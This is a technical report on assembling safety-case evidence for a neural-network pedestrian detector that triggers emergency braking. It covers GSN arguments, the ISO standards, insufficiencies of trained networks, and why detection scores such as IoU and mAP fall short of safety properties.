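# Using Design Rationale, Training Measures and Explanations as Safety Evidence for Neural Networks

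## What a safety case demands and why neural networks make it hard

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The manufacturer writes it, and an assessor from outside the development team looks for places where the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Engineers know how to do this for brakes, relays and conventional software, but neural networks are harder. Their behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters that a computer has fitted to example data, while most of the usual evidence depends on having a program that people wrote and others can read. Part of the response has been to add evidence about the reasons for the network's design, the steps developers took in training to remove a known weakness, and whatever an inspection of the finished network reveals about how it produces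 its outputs.

This report uses a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking as its example throughout. A neural network takes each image from a car's forward-facing camera and lists the people it detects, each with a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A second component tracks these detections across images, works out whether the car is about to hit someone, and if so applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. The detector can miss a person, in which case the car may not brake. It can also report a person where there is only a shadow or a poster, and then the car brakes hard with other traffic behind it. All figures for this car are invented for illustration.

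### Claims, strategies and evidence

The argument starts from hazards, the system states that might lead to an accident. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) describes how automotive engineers list the hazards, assess each for probability, acceptability and controllability, look for root causes, and write safety requirements that reduce the risk. One hazard for the braking car is that it doesn't slow down for a person in the road. A missed detection is one root cause, so one requirement is that the detector find every pedestrian in the braking zone in time. Such a requirement expresses a safety property, a statement about behaviour whose violation can contribute to harm.

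The word "acceptably" matters in the definition because functional safety engineering, as Borg notes, assumes that zero risk is unattainable and that engineers must reduce intolerable risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A manufacturer therefore has to justify the claim that the detector's remaining misses are rare enough, given what the rest of the car can do to catch them, rather than prove that the detector never misses anyone.

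Many safety engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language with a fixed shape for each kind of statement. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN users call a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the step of reasoning by which the author breaks a claim into narrower ones. A circle holds a reference to an item of evidence, or "solution". Arrows run from each statement down to whatever supports it. Reduced to three nodes, the argument for the braking car might look like this:

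- Claim (rectangle): the detector finds pedestrians in the braking zone early enough for the car to stop.
- Strategy (parallelogram): argue separately for each lighting condition in which the car may drive.
- Evidence (circle): a test report in which the detector found 970 of 1,000 pedestrians at night early enough.

A full diagram would have another row of claims between the strategy and the evidence, one each for daylight, dusk and night, because GSN does not allow an arrow straight from a strategy to a solution. Drawing that row shows that the report covers night but there is no evidence for dusk. Nobody has said whether 970 in 1,000 is enough, either. The diagram would also have a side node that names the operating domain, the specified conditions of road, weather, light and traffic in which the system may be used, since "each lighting condition" has no meaning until someone lists them.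 GSN helps a reader find such gaps, but it does not check the reasoning, and an author can draw a bad argument in correct notation.

### The evidence that ordinary software provides

Suppose the component that applies the brakes is conventional code, and a safety requirement is that it brake whenever the predicted time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. A programmer writes a function that checks this condition, and a tester writes cases at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds. The team records links from the requirement to the function and from the function to the tests, so that an assessor can trace any requirement to its code and tests, or find out why any line of code exists. Engineers call this traceability, and Borg describes complete traceability from safety requirements through implementation to test cases as the backbone of the evidence in a safety case.

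Two other kinds of evidence depend on it. In a code review, a second engineer reads the function against the requirement and can notice that the programmer typed "greater than" for "less than". Coverage measurement records which parts of the code the tests have run. If the tests exercise 40 of 50 branches, coverage is 80 per cent, and the team must either test the other ten or explain why they are there. Both methods work because engineers can tell what each part of the program is for. They can see that the line comparing a time with 1.5 relates to the requirement, and when a test fails, they can trace the failure to a line and correct it.

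### Where the trace breaks

Nobody writes the detector's behaviour in that way. The team gathers images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians, then chooses an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections in the network) and a loss function, a formula that turns the difference between the network's output and the annotators' marks into a single number. With a common formula, a confidence of 0.6 for a real pedestrian gives a loss of 0.51, and a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to reduce the loss. If raising a weight of 0.40 would increase the loss at a rate of 2, and the step size is 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02, to 0.38. It adjusts every other weight in the same way, then repeats the process with the next batch of images, for many thousands of rounds.

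Engineers can still review the source code, which loads images, multiplies matrices and computes the loss, but no line of it defines a pedestrian. Trained on different images and labels, the same code would have produced a dog detector. Code coverage is no longer a meaningful measure of testing either, because processing a single photograph of one street runs practically all of the code that computes the network's output. Borg therefore lists source code review and exhaustive coverage testing among the techniques in the automotive safety standard that do not carry over directly, and points out that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

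His central question is where a trace from a safety requirement should end when a neural network implements the required function. He suggests it could end at the source code that calls the machine learning library, the trained model, its architecture, its weights, or particular training examples. He suspects that assessors will want more than one of these, since safety evidence tends to be exhaustive.

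None of the candidates is satisfactory alone. The calling code is readable but, as the dog detector shows, hardly specific to the requirement. An architecture can rule some things out without ensuring that the network learns anything in particular. For example, a network that works on a coarse version of the image may be unable to detect a distant child. Training examples are readable and specific, and an assessor can count the pictures of people at dusk, but their presence in the data does not prove that the network used them. The weights completely determine the network's behaviour, but no one can read them.

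In a short paper, Borg describes a problem and asks for help solving it, but proposes no method. The paper does make clear that a method would have to supply an argument where a conventional safety case has a link that an assessor can follow. The argument must show, with some measurement to support it, that a given design decision, choice of data or training step bears on the requirement in the way the developers believe.

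### How engineers score a detector

Testing carries over to neural networks better than review or coverage does. A team can still run the detector on images kept out of training and compare its output with the annotators' labels. The usual measures come from computer vision research.

A bounding box is an upright rectangle around an object, stored as the coordinates of its edges. Say an annotator's box for one pedestrian runs from 100 to 140 pixels across the image and from 50 to 150 pixels down it, which gives an area of 4,000 square pixels. The detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

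IoU = 3,000 / (4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000) = 0.6

An IoU of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. Testers accept a detection as a match if its IoU is above a set threshold, often 0.5, so this detection is a match.

Suppose a test set has 100 marked pedestrians and the detector returns 90 boxes, 81 of which the testers match to pedestrians. The other 9 boxes are false positives, reports of a pedestrian where the annotators marked none. The 19 pedestrians without a matching box are false negatives, or misses. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 81/90 or 0.90. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector found, here 81/100 or 0.81. The team can trade precision for recall by lowering the minimum confidence for accepting a detection. The detector might then return 150 boxes and find 90 of the 100 pedestrians, which would raise recall to 0.90 but lower precision to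 0.60.

Average precision condenses this trade-off into one figure. Suppose a test contains two pedestrians and the detector makes three detections. Ranked by confidence, the first and third are correct and the second is wrong. After the first detection, the detector has found half of the pedestrians with a precision of 1. After the third, it has found both with a precision of two thirds. Weighting each precision by the recall gained gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over the object classes. If the same network scores 0.63 on cyclists, its mAP over the two classes is 0.73. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. None of these figures depends on how near a missed pedestrian was to the car, which limits their use as evidence of safety.

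### What the three ISO documents cover

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to the braking car, and they are easiest to tell apart by the kind of problem each one addresses.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory chip that corrupts one of the network's weights or a programming error in the code that resizes the camera image. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well the system performs when everything works as designed. Yet a detector can overlook a woman in a dark coat at dusk even when its hardware and code have no faults.

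That case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which addresses risk from functional insufficiencies. These are weaknesses that can lead to unsafe output even though nothing has broken. The weakness may be in the specification, for instance if nobody thought to include people in wheelchairs, or in the performance of the part that implements it, as with the woman in the dark coat. The main applications of the planned second edition include emergency intervention systems, and its scope excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers.

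Neither standard gives much help with a function learned through training. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to provide that help. It applies to AI elements in series-production vehicles, deals mainly with machine learning, and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. It doesn't give details for particular methods such as deep neural networks. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before reaching the agreement that a full International Standard requires.

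Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a camera-based traffic sign detector, which is similar to the pedestrian detector. One of his requirements is that the network correctly detect and locate stop signs on the planned path in 95 per cent of frames where a sign is within 80 metres. He leaves random hardware faults and ordinary programming faults to ISO 26262. For everything else, developers must trace each refined requirement on the network either up to a requirement on the wider system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency.

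Below the requirement on the network, developers in Hawkins's account must instead justify that the chosen AI technology can meet it, and must argue that their measures in architecture and development are effective. They must also report any part of the input space where the network falls short, so that the designers of the wider system can compensate. This partly answers Borg, because it keeps the trace intact down to the requirement on the network and replaces the link to code with a reasoned justification. How good that justification has to be is still largely up to the developer and the assessor.

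All three documents are under revision in late 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of a new Part 8, which covers supporting processes, and also put Part 10, the general guideline, to a ballot. The revision of ISO 21448 is at a much earlier stage. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

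ISO/PAS 8800 has the least settled future. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publication, and has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full International Standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* to set general requirements that apply to any technology. Detailed requirements for machine learning, which developers of pedestrian detectors need most, would follow in later parts. ISO has also been preparing a companion report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, since June 2026. A safety case written now has to rely on the 2018, 2022 and 2024 editions, and it would help to record which edition was used.

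### Explanations for assessors and explanations for drivers

If the weights are unreadable, people will naturally want them explained, but explanations serve several purposes and a safety case needs only some of them. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a seminar working group's definition of explanation that depends on the audience. A representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if and only if working through the representation makes a representative member of that group understand the thing.

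The group's example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. The log of incoming messages explains this perfectly to an engineer. An average driver could not use the log and needs a symbol on the map, although both carry the same information.

Aviation regulators have drawn a similar line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, on how to assure neural networks in aircraft. Their non-binding report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), gives explainability one role in human–machine interaction and another in "learning assurance", the control of the process that produces the network. The March 2024 edition of EASA's own guidance also distinguishes the explainability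 that developers and authorities need from the operational explainability that end users need.

Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process. The traditional V runs from requirements down to implementation and back up through verification. Cima and colleagues add a middle section, in which the team prepares the data and chooses the metrics, the candidate architectures and the rule for selecting a model. After training, it evaluates the chosen model on test data. The team then transfers the model to the target hardware and verifies it again. Choices that a research group might make informally, by trial and error, become planned steps that an assessor can ask the team to justify.

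In the braking car, an explanation for the driver matters little, because the whole event lasts a second or two and a message such as "braked for pedestrian" can only come afterwards. Developers and assessors need far more, and their needs differ. A developer who wants to know why the network missed the woman in the dark coat may learn a good deal from a heatmap, an image that marks how much each region of the picture contributed to the output. An assessor has to judge whether the network will miss others like her in streets that nobody photographed, and one heatmap helps little with that. Under the seminar's definition, the heatmap is only a candidate for an explanation until somebody has checked whether the assessor understands anything from it. That is a question about people, which the working group refers to psychology and the cognitive sciences.

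## Laying out the argument and choosing evidence for each claim

By the time anyone asks for a safety case, a development team usually has test reports, training records, heatmaps and minutes of design reviews. The team still has to argue how these support its safety claims, which takes more than filing them under headings. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, treats the argumentation as a separate piece of work, which must show how each documented result contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk. Writing the argument first helps the team find claims that have no evidence and decide what would count against a claim before it has seen any results. If the team leaves the argument until last, it will be tempted to claim whatever its evidence supports.

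*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN, the notation used to draw the argument, offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For the pedestrian detector, much of the argument's content has to come from what engineers know about how neural networks fail.

### How a trained network can fall short

In 2020, engineers from Continental, Bosch, Valeo, Volkswagen and elsewhere built an argument on that basis as part of KI Absicherung, a German research project that used pedestrian detection as its test case. They started from four insufficiencies.

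The black-box property means that people cannot tell which features of an image the network relies on, and these may be features no person would choose. This weakens the safety case, although it doesn't cause a collision by itself. An assessor who has seen the detector find a man at a bus stop will assume that it would still find him with a different advertisement behind him. Nobody can confirm this by reading the weights, so the safety case needs separate evidence for it.

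The remaining insufficiencies concern generalisation, which is how well the network performs on unseen images compared with those used in training. They can lead directly to a missed pedestrian:

- Poor simple generalisation: the network does badly on images whose content is close to the training data but differs in a few attributes, such as the weather. A common cause is that few of the training images showed rain.
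- Faulty internal logic: the network has learned a wrong rule from a coincidence in the data. If most pedestrians in the training images stood below traffic lights, it may report people below every traffic light and overlook those elsewhere.
- Instability: a slight change to the image, perhaps too small for a person to notice, changes the output. Dust on the lens, a faulty pixel, a replacement camera or a deliberate attack could all have this effect.

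The same miss can come from any of the three. The detector may miss the woman in the dark coat because its training set has too few images of people at dusk, because it depends on a traffic light that isn't there, or because the camera produces more noise in low light. Adding dusk images should help in the first case, but in the second it may do nothing, or even reinforce the wrong rule if the new images also come from junctions with traffic lights.

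### The goal tree for the pedestrian detector

The KI Absicherung engineers turned each generalisation problem into a goal. Applied to the braking car, their tree looks like this:

- Top claim: within the operating domain, the detector finds pedestrians in the braking zone early enough, with misses no more frequent than the rest of the car can tolerate.
  - Claim 1, against poor simple generalisation: the detector performs well enough on a set of images that covers the relevant aspects of the operating domain.
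    - 1.1: it performs well enough overall.
    - 1.2: it performs well enough in each safety-critical subset, such as children, partly hidden people or rain at night.
  - Claim 2, against faulty internal logic: the detector recognises people in the way the developers assume when they interpret its test results.
    - 2.1: it represents relevant features internally, such as heads and legs.
    - 2.2: it draws the right conclusions from them, for example that a head belongs to a person.
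  - Claim 3, against instability: realistic slight disturbances do not change what the detector finds.
    - 3.1 and onwards: one claim for each kind of disturbance, such as sensor noise, dirt or a shifted camera.

The black-box property has no separate branch in the argument because it affects how well the team can support the other claims. It affects claim 2 most, where developers must either specify a feature or rule in advance and verify it, or extract what the network has learned and inspect the result. The strength of claim 3 depends on how complete the list of disturbances is, and finding all the realistic ones is an open problem.

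The test set is too small to support Claim 1.2 equally well for every combination of conditions. Four age groups, three degrees of occlusion, five kinds of weather and three lighting conditions make 180 combinations. A test set of 9,000 pedestrians, spread evenly, has 50 for each. Even if the detector finds all 50, its true miss rate for that combination could be nearly 6 per cent, since a detector with a 5.8 per cent miss rate would find all 50 about one time in twenty. The team therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most, and record that choice in the tree so that an assessor can dispute it.

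A claim such as "performs well enough" also needs a criterion. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for setting one and applies it to a driverless regional train. The team selects the relevant concerns from a published list and breaks each down until it is measurable, so that "lack of robustness" becomes resistance to fog or heavy rain. The team then writes a requirement that is either met or not met, and alternates between measuring and correcting until it is met.

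Some items on such a list, such as poor design choices, have no numerical measure. For these choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that developers have justified them and that at least *n* independent experts have approved the reasons, with *n* depending on how critical the application is. This makes design rationale, the recorded reasons for a decision, part of the argument. Approval alone is still weak evidence, because experts with the same habits can approve the same mistake. Reviewers can check a rationale that predicts a measurable effect, such as "this input resolution is enough to find a child at 40 metres".

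A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether the list of insufficiencies is complete. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, adds wrong labels, unreliable confidence scores, overlap between training and test data, and operating conditions that drift over time. A team should therefore collect evidence that any unknown problems are tolerable, as well as evidence that it has dealt with the known ones.

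### Four categories of evidence

One way to sort the evidence is to trace a failure from its cause. Suppose too few training images show people at dusk, so the network detects them poorly and the car does not brake for the woman in the dark coat one evening. The team can get a different category of evidence from each of four activities: counting failures in a test, examining the network for the insufficiency, acting on the cause during development, and catching the error while the car is driving.

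Evidence on residual failure rates, such as a test report on missed pedestrians, directly estimates how often the detector fails. It relates more directly to the top claim than any other category of evidence. However, testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible images, and the network may behave erratically on images that fall between the tested ones, so the estimated failure rate alone is rarely sufficient. The test report should also define the conditions it covers, justify the IoU threshold and explain which misses count as relevant to safety.

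Evaluation of insufficiencies looks for a particular weakness. To test stability, for instance, the team can add rain, blur or noise to test images, at strengths taken from the operating domain and the camera's data, and check whether performance holds. Explanations of the trained network mostly belong in this category. A heatmap may suggest that the detector responds to a traffic light, and a concept model, a small model trained on the network's internal activations, may show whether those activations contain information about legs. Such results can expose a problem that isn't visible in the average score. They cannot show how often the problem will matter on the road, and finding no problem is evidence only about the weakness the team looked for.

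Design rationale and training measures fall under design-time controls, for which the evidence must show that steps taken during development had an effect. The best evidence is a measured reduction in the insufficiency, but often the team cannot isolate the effect of one decision and has to argue qualitatively or report how rigorously it applied the measure. Reporting rigour is a poor substitute for showing an effect, because a record that annotators checked every label twice, though useful, doesn't show whether the second check removed any errors that mattered to the detector.

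Operation-time controls limit the harm from remaining weaknesses. A rain sensor can reveal that the car has left its operating domain, and a monitor can flag images unlike the training data. The evidence for a control comes from testing it, for example by measuring how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Many monitors rely on the network becoming less certain in unfamiliar conditions. The team must test whether this happens, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Even a good monitor provides little evidence about misses in ordinary conditions, because the images there look familiar.

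For every category, Schwalbe requires that the method be appropriate in theory, known to work and correctly applied. A heatmap can easily look convincing even when the method behind it fails the first two requirements. Evidence for a performance claim also needs a suitable metric, enough representative test data and stated assumptions about the surrounding system.

### Producing the evidence in workstreams

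Machine learning specialists know which measures might work, and safety engineers know which claims need support, but few people know both. An evidence workstream brings them together to deal with a particular insufficiency. It has four roles:

- The method developer implements the measure, states what data it needs and helps to define the metrics.
- The data engineer creates and manages the dataset and estimates how well it covers the operating domain.
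- The test engineer specifies the tests of effectiveness, including test data and metrics.
- The safety engineer checks that the measure and the test results are valid, and turns them into evidence for the safety case.

Suppose the workstream has to reduce the number of pedestrians the network misses at dusk. Its catalogue lists several possible measures, including darkened copies of daytime images and a loss function that penalises missed pedestrians more heavily. The method developer and the safety engineer rank them. Before anyone implements the top-ranked measure, the test engineer designs the test, and the data engineer checks whether there are enough dusk images for a statistically meaningful result. The method developer then builds the measure and runs the test. If the network misses sufficiently fewer pedestrians, the workstream adds the measure to the system and includes the test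 result in the safety case.

If they don't, the workstream can combine or tune measures and test again, or take another candidate from the catalogue and design a new test for it. The team may also have to revisit the requirements or the system architecture, for example by adding a radar sensor or excluding unlit roads from the operating domain.

Fixing the test before the measure exists prevents the developers from choosing whichever metric happens to improve. However, the method developer tests their own work, so the strength of the evidence depends a good deal on how independent the safety engineer is. The loop can also succeed by luck. If each of ten useless measures has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. An assessor therefore also needs to know about the failed attempts, which is one reason to keep a development log.

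### Two lines of argument

Even if every workstream succeeds, the car may still not be safe enough. KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022) notes that AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a widely used procedure for building such arguments, does not define "sufficiently safe" for an AI system. The article, by Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, describes a proposal from the ExamAI project with two independent lines of argument. The first is meant to show that developers have reduced the risk as far as practicable, by choosing the most effective combination of measures and implementing it as well as the costs and benefits justify. The second gives quantitative evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

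Neither line of argument is enough on its own. A traffic sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best that current technology allows and still be too unreliable for a car to use at junctions. A team that has met its numerical target could still ignore a cheap measure that would prevent further deaths. The target comes from outside the network. Society might ask, for example, that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers, and engineers then have to work out what that requires of the recogniser.

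The quantitative line of argument needs a test on data that the team has not used to build or improve the network. Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 relevant pedestrians, and the team accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming this. The team then needs 9,206 independent test cases without a miss, because a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass them all with a probability of 0.999^9206, or roughly 0.0001. Successive images of the same man crossing the road do not count as independent cases.

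Design rationale mainly supports the claim that the team did what was practicable. Developers fit the network to data and choose among alternatives, often by trial and error, and none of this measures the final failure rate. There is also rarely a basis for fixed pass marks; no standard could sensibly demand a particular number of layers or training rounds. Developers can instead show which alternatives they considered, what benefit each brought, and why they stopped searching. For instance, they might search over training settings until further trials bring no reasonable improvement. The same reasoning applies to most training measures and to explanations that developers use to improve the network.

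Explanations also matter to the second line, because a failure rate measured on a test sample needs other evidence before anyone can extend it to untested images. Explanations can't improve the rate, but they can give an assessor grounds to reject it as an estimate for those images. Suppose a heatmap study finds that the detector relies on zebra crossings, and most of the test pedestrians were standing on one. The measured miss rate is still correct for that sample, but it isn't a good estimate for roads without crossings.

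The claim about practicability has a gap too, because engineers still know little about which measures for neural networks work best. An assessor can check that the team compared five options, but not that a sixth would have been no better. Data from cars on the road could gradually fill that gap if manufacturers collect them and revise the argument when the data contradict it.

### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

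If a safety case relies on an explanation, the explanation needs an argument of its own. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable one in GSN. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and the author has to specify the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. Three claims support it:

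- Right method: the method explains the right thing, and its account is faithful to how the model works.
- Right context: the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- Right format: that audience can understand it and finds it relevant.

For the braking car, one version might read, "When the detector misses a pedestrian in a test, heatmaps allow the assessor to tell whether it was responding to the surroundings." The context is easy to establish, since the assessor works at a desk with plenty of time, but faithfulness is much harder. Ward and Habli cite research showing that explanations produced after training can mislead people even when the explanations closely match the model's outputs. Such explanations may not capture causes, several quite different ones may match equally well, and a small change to the input can produce a different one.

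Their worked example avoids the problem by changing the design. In DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease, one network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order and can inspect the map. Ward and Habli argue that this makes the system's logic transparent even though neither network is. The map shows which tissue the first network recognised but not why the second network drew a particular diagnosis from it, so the claim of transparency holds only for the system's structure. A pedestrian detector could likewise output body parts before people, and the decision to build it that way would be design rationale.

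Ward and Habli also match explanations to stages of development. Developers can use explanations to find gaps in the training data, guide the design and look for weaknesses during verification, while accident investigators need an explanation of one particular decision. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly finds explanation methods valuable in a safety argument, but concludes that they cannot assure safety by themselves.

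### Templates and what they leave out

A team can adapt an existing safety case or argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, organised around the 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The system is a demonstrator for a simulated rural road, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) takes an existing argument pattern for object detection in automated parking and computes confidence values that link its claims to the evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds patterns for a driving system that takes instructions in language, with one for accepting adequate instructions and another for rejecting instructions. The braking car's team could leave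 out both of these patterns because the car takes no instructions.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds general templates from a review of 112 studies. One of them, the root-cause argument, is useful for training measures. The team records the failures it observed, lists competing explanations, tests them by removing or altering parts of the system, and then shows that a correction aimed at the surviving explanation removes the hazard. For the misses at dusk, the team would have to rule out sensor noise before crediting the new training images.

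The review also shows that authors seldom use explanations as evidence. It classifies about 40 studies as explicitly using tests or other observations of behaviour, and only six as using what Lee and colleagues call mechanistic evidence, which traces behaviour to the model's internal workings. Many of the arguments have gaps that a template could easily conceal. Authors claim that a system is "no worse than" another without establishing that the other is safe, or report tests without saying how independent, recent or reproducible they are. At most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release.

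One precaution is to write down, next to each claim, the finding that would refute it. The table does this for the braking car.

| Claim | Insufficiency | Evidence | Finding that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in every safety-critical combination of light, weather, age and occlusion. | Poor simple generalisation | Test results for each combination, with the number of cases and the statistical uncertainty | The miss rate in one combination is above its limit, even if the overall rate is good. |
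| The chosen input resolution is enough to find a distant child. | Poor simple generalisation, from an unsuitable design choice | Design rationale with test results for the alternatives | The chosen resolution misses distant children in the braking zone. |
| Darkened training images reduced misses at dusk. | Poor simple generalisation | Comparison of networks trained with and without these images | The difference is no larger than between repeated training runs of the same network. |
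| The detector represents legs internally. | Faulty internal logic | A concept model that locates legs in new images | The concept model does no better on this network than on an untrained one. |
| The detector responds to people rather than to their usual surroundings. | Faulty internal logic | Heatmaps, and tests on edited images | The detector loses a person when an editor removes the traffic light above them. |
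| Ordinary dirt and camera noise do not hide pedestrians. | Instability | Tests with disturbances at strengths measured on the real camera | A realistic amount of dirt makes the detector lose a person it had found. |
| Heatmaps help the assessor to understand misses. | Black-box property | A test of faithfulness and a trial with assessors | Assessors predict further misses no better with heatmaps than without them. |
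| The monitor recognises conditions outside the operating domain. | Any that remain in unfamiliar conditions | Tests on images from inside and outside the domain | The monitor reports normal conditions in heavy snow while the detector is missing people. |
| The detector's miss rate is below the target. | All, including unknown ones | A final test on representative data that the team has not used before | The statistical upper limit on the miss rate is above the target. |

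## Why detection scores do not state a safety property

Several claims about the braking car depend on its miss rate, so the team has to decide what counts as a miss. They could use the benchmark definition, which counts a pedestrian as missed if no detection has an IoU of at least 0.5. That is good enough for ranking detectors, which is what benchmarks are for. In a safety case, the team wants to argue that a detector scoring above some threshold has a safety property, such as finding every pedestrian in the braking zone in time. An assessor can test this argument by looking for a detector that passes the threshold but lacks the property. Such detectors are easy to construct for the usual scores.

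### Good overlap and poor cover

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) make this objection to IoU in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high. One detector returns a narrower box, 40 by 100, inside the annotator's box. Another returns a larger box, 100 by 120, that surrounds the annotator's box.

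IoU of the narrow box = 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.80

IoU of the large box = 5,000 / 12,000 = 0.42

A benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the narrow box. It rejects the large one and counts it as both a false positive and a miss. Yet the narrow box leaves a fifth of the pedestrian's box uncovered, while the large box covers all of it.

Whether the uncovered strip is dangerous depends on the motion planner, the component that chooses the car's path. Cheng and colleagues assume a planner with no safety buffer, which may treat everything outside a predicted box as free road but never enters the box. The car could then hit the person in the narrow box but not the one in the large box. They therefore call a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box.

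The conclusion would change with a different planner. Suppose the pedestrian is 17 metres away and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that 10 pixels correspond to 17 centimetres at that distance. A planner that keeps half a metre away from every box would compensate for the missing strip. However, an IoU of 0.5 guarantees only that the prediction covers half of the labelled box, so the uncovered part could be 25 pixels wide, or about 43 centimetres, and the half-metre buffer would only just be enough. The safety case therefore has to state the buffer alongside any claim about boxes.

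Containment is closer to a safety property than IoU is, but it can't be the only requirement. A detector that always drew one box around the entire image would satisfy it for every pedestrian, and the car would brake all the time. The team would have to limit false alarms and oversized boxes separately. The team would also have to check that the annotators' boxes surround the people, because the definition compares predictions with those boxes.

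A detector that outputs three-dimensional boxes can also place a box too far away, even when the box is large enough to cover the object in the image. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two inaccurate predictions for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU and the same position error, but one places the truck farther away than it is and leaves its near end uncovered. A planner that relied on this prediction could overestimate the space ahead.

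Without further processing, raising the IoU threshold guarantees containment only if the threshold is 1. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that a team relying on mAP has to make the detector perfect before it can claim safety. The leading detector they cite from 2021 had an mAP of 78.5 per cent on COCO, a standard benchmark. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) show in *Unaligned but Safe* that a lower IoU threshold can guarantee containment if a later step enlarges every box enough. Another option is to replace IoU, for instance with the share of the labelled box that the prediction covers, as *USC* (2022) proposes. That share is 0.80 for the narrow box and 1 for the large one.

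### What an average hides

Even with a sound definition of a miss, the team still has to decide which pedestrians to count. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 50 are critical, meaning that the car could hit them if the detector missed them, given the car's speed and their distance and motion. The other 950 are, for example, on a distant pavement or walking away from the road. Detectors A and B each miss 50 people, so both have a recall of 0.95. Detector A finds all 50 critical pedestrians, but Detector B misses 10 of them, so its recall on critical pedestrians is only 0.80.

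A third detector could miss every critical pedestrian, find everyone else, and have the same overall recall. In general, if *r* is the overall recall and *c* is the critical share of the test set, then

highest possible miss rate among critical pedestrians = (1 − *r*) / *c*, up to a maximum of 1

Here that is 0.05 / 0.05, or 1, so a detector with a recall of 0.95 could miss all 50 critical pedestrians. The team would need an overall recall of 0.999 to be sure, from that figure alone, that the detector misses at most one of them.

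Real detectors are unlikely to behave as badly as this worst case. Nearby people are larger in the image and usually easier to find, so the overall figure may even understate how well a detector finds them. But a child who steps out from between parked cars is also critical, and is hard to detect. The team has to count critical pedestrians separately to learn which effect is stronger, and 50 of them are too few for a reliable miss rate.

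Liao and colleagues report that in earlier work they compared detectors' scores with the collision rates of a simulated vehicle that acted on the detections. The absolute correlation with collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that also rewards predictions for covering the side of an object that faces the car. Squaring these figures suggests that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate between detectors, and the other score for about 86 per cent.

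So mAP contains information about safety, but a correlation across detectors doesn't show which mAP is high enough. The designers of the competing score also made the comparison and relied on simulation, so an independent replication would be valuable. In their newer study of detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, Liao and colleagues again found that a higher mAP doesn't always come with a better result on their safety-oriented score.

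### From stop signs to a single score

The traffic sign example by Hawkins, which the British standards body BSI published, shows how a score can replace a safety requirement during careful work. It starts from the vehicle:

1. A safety analysis determines how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. The number of stop signs expected on such a journey turns this into an acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
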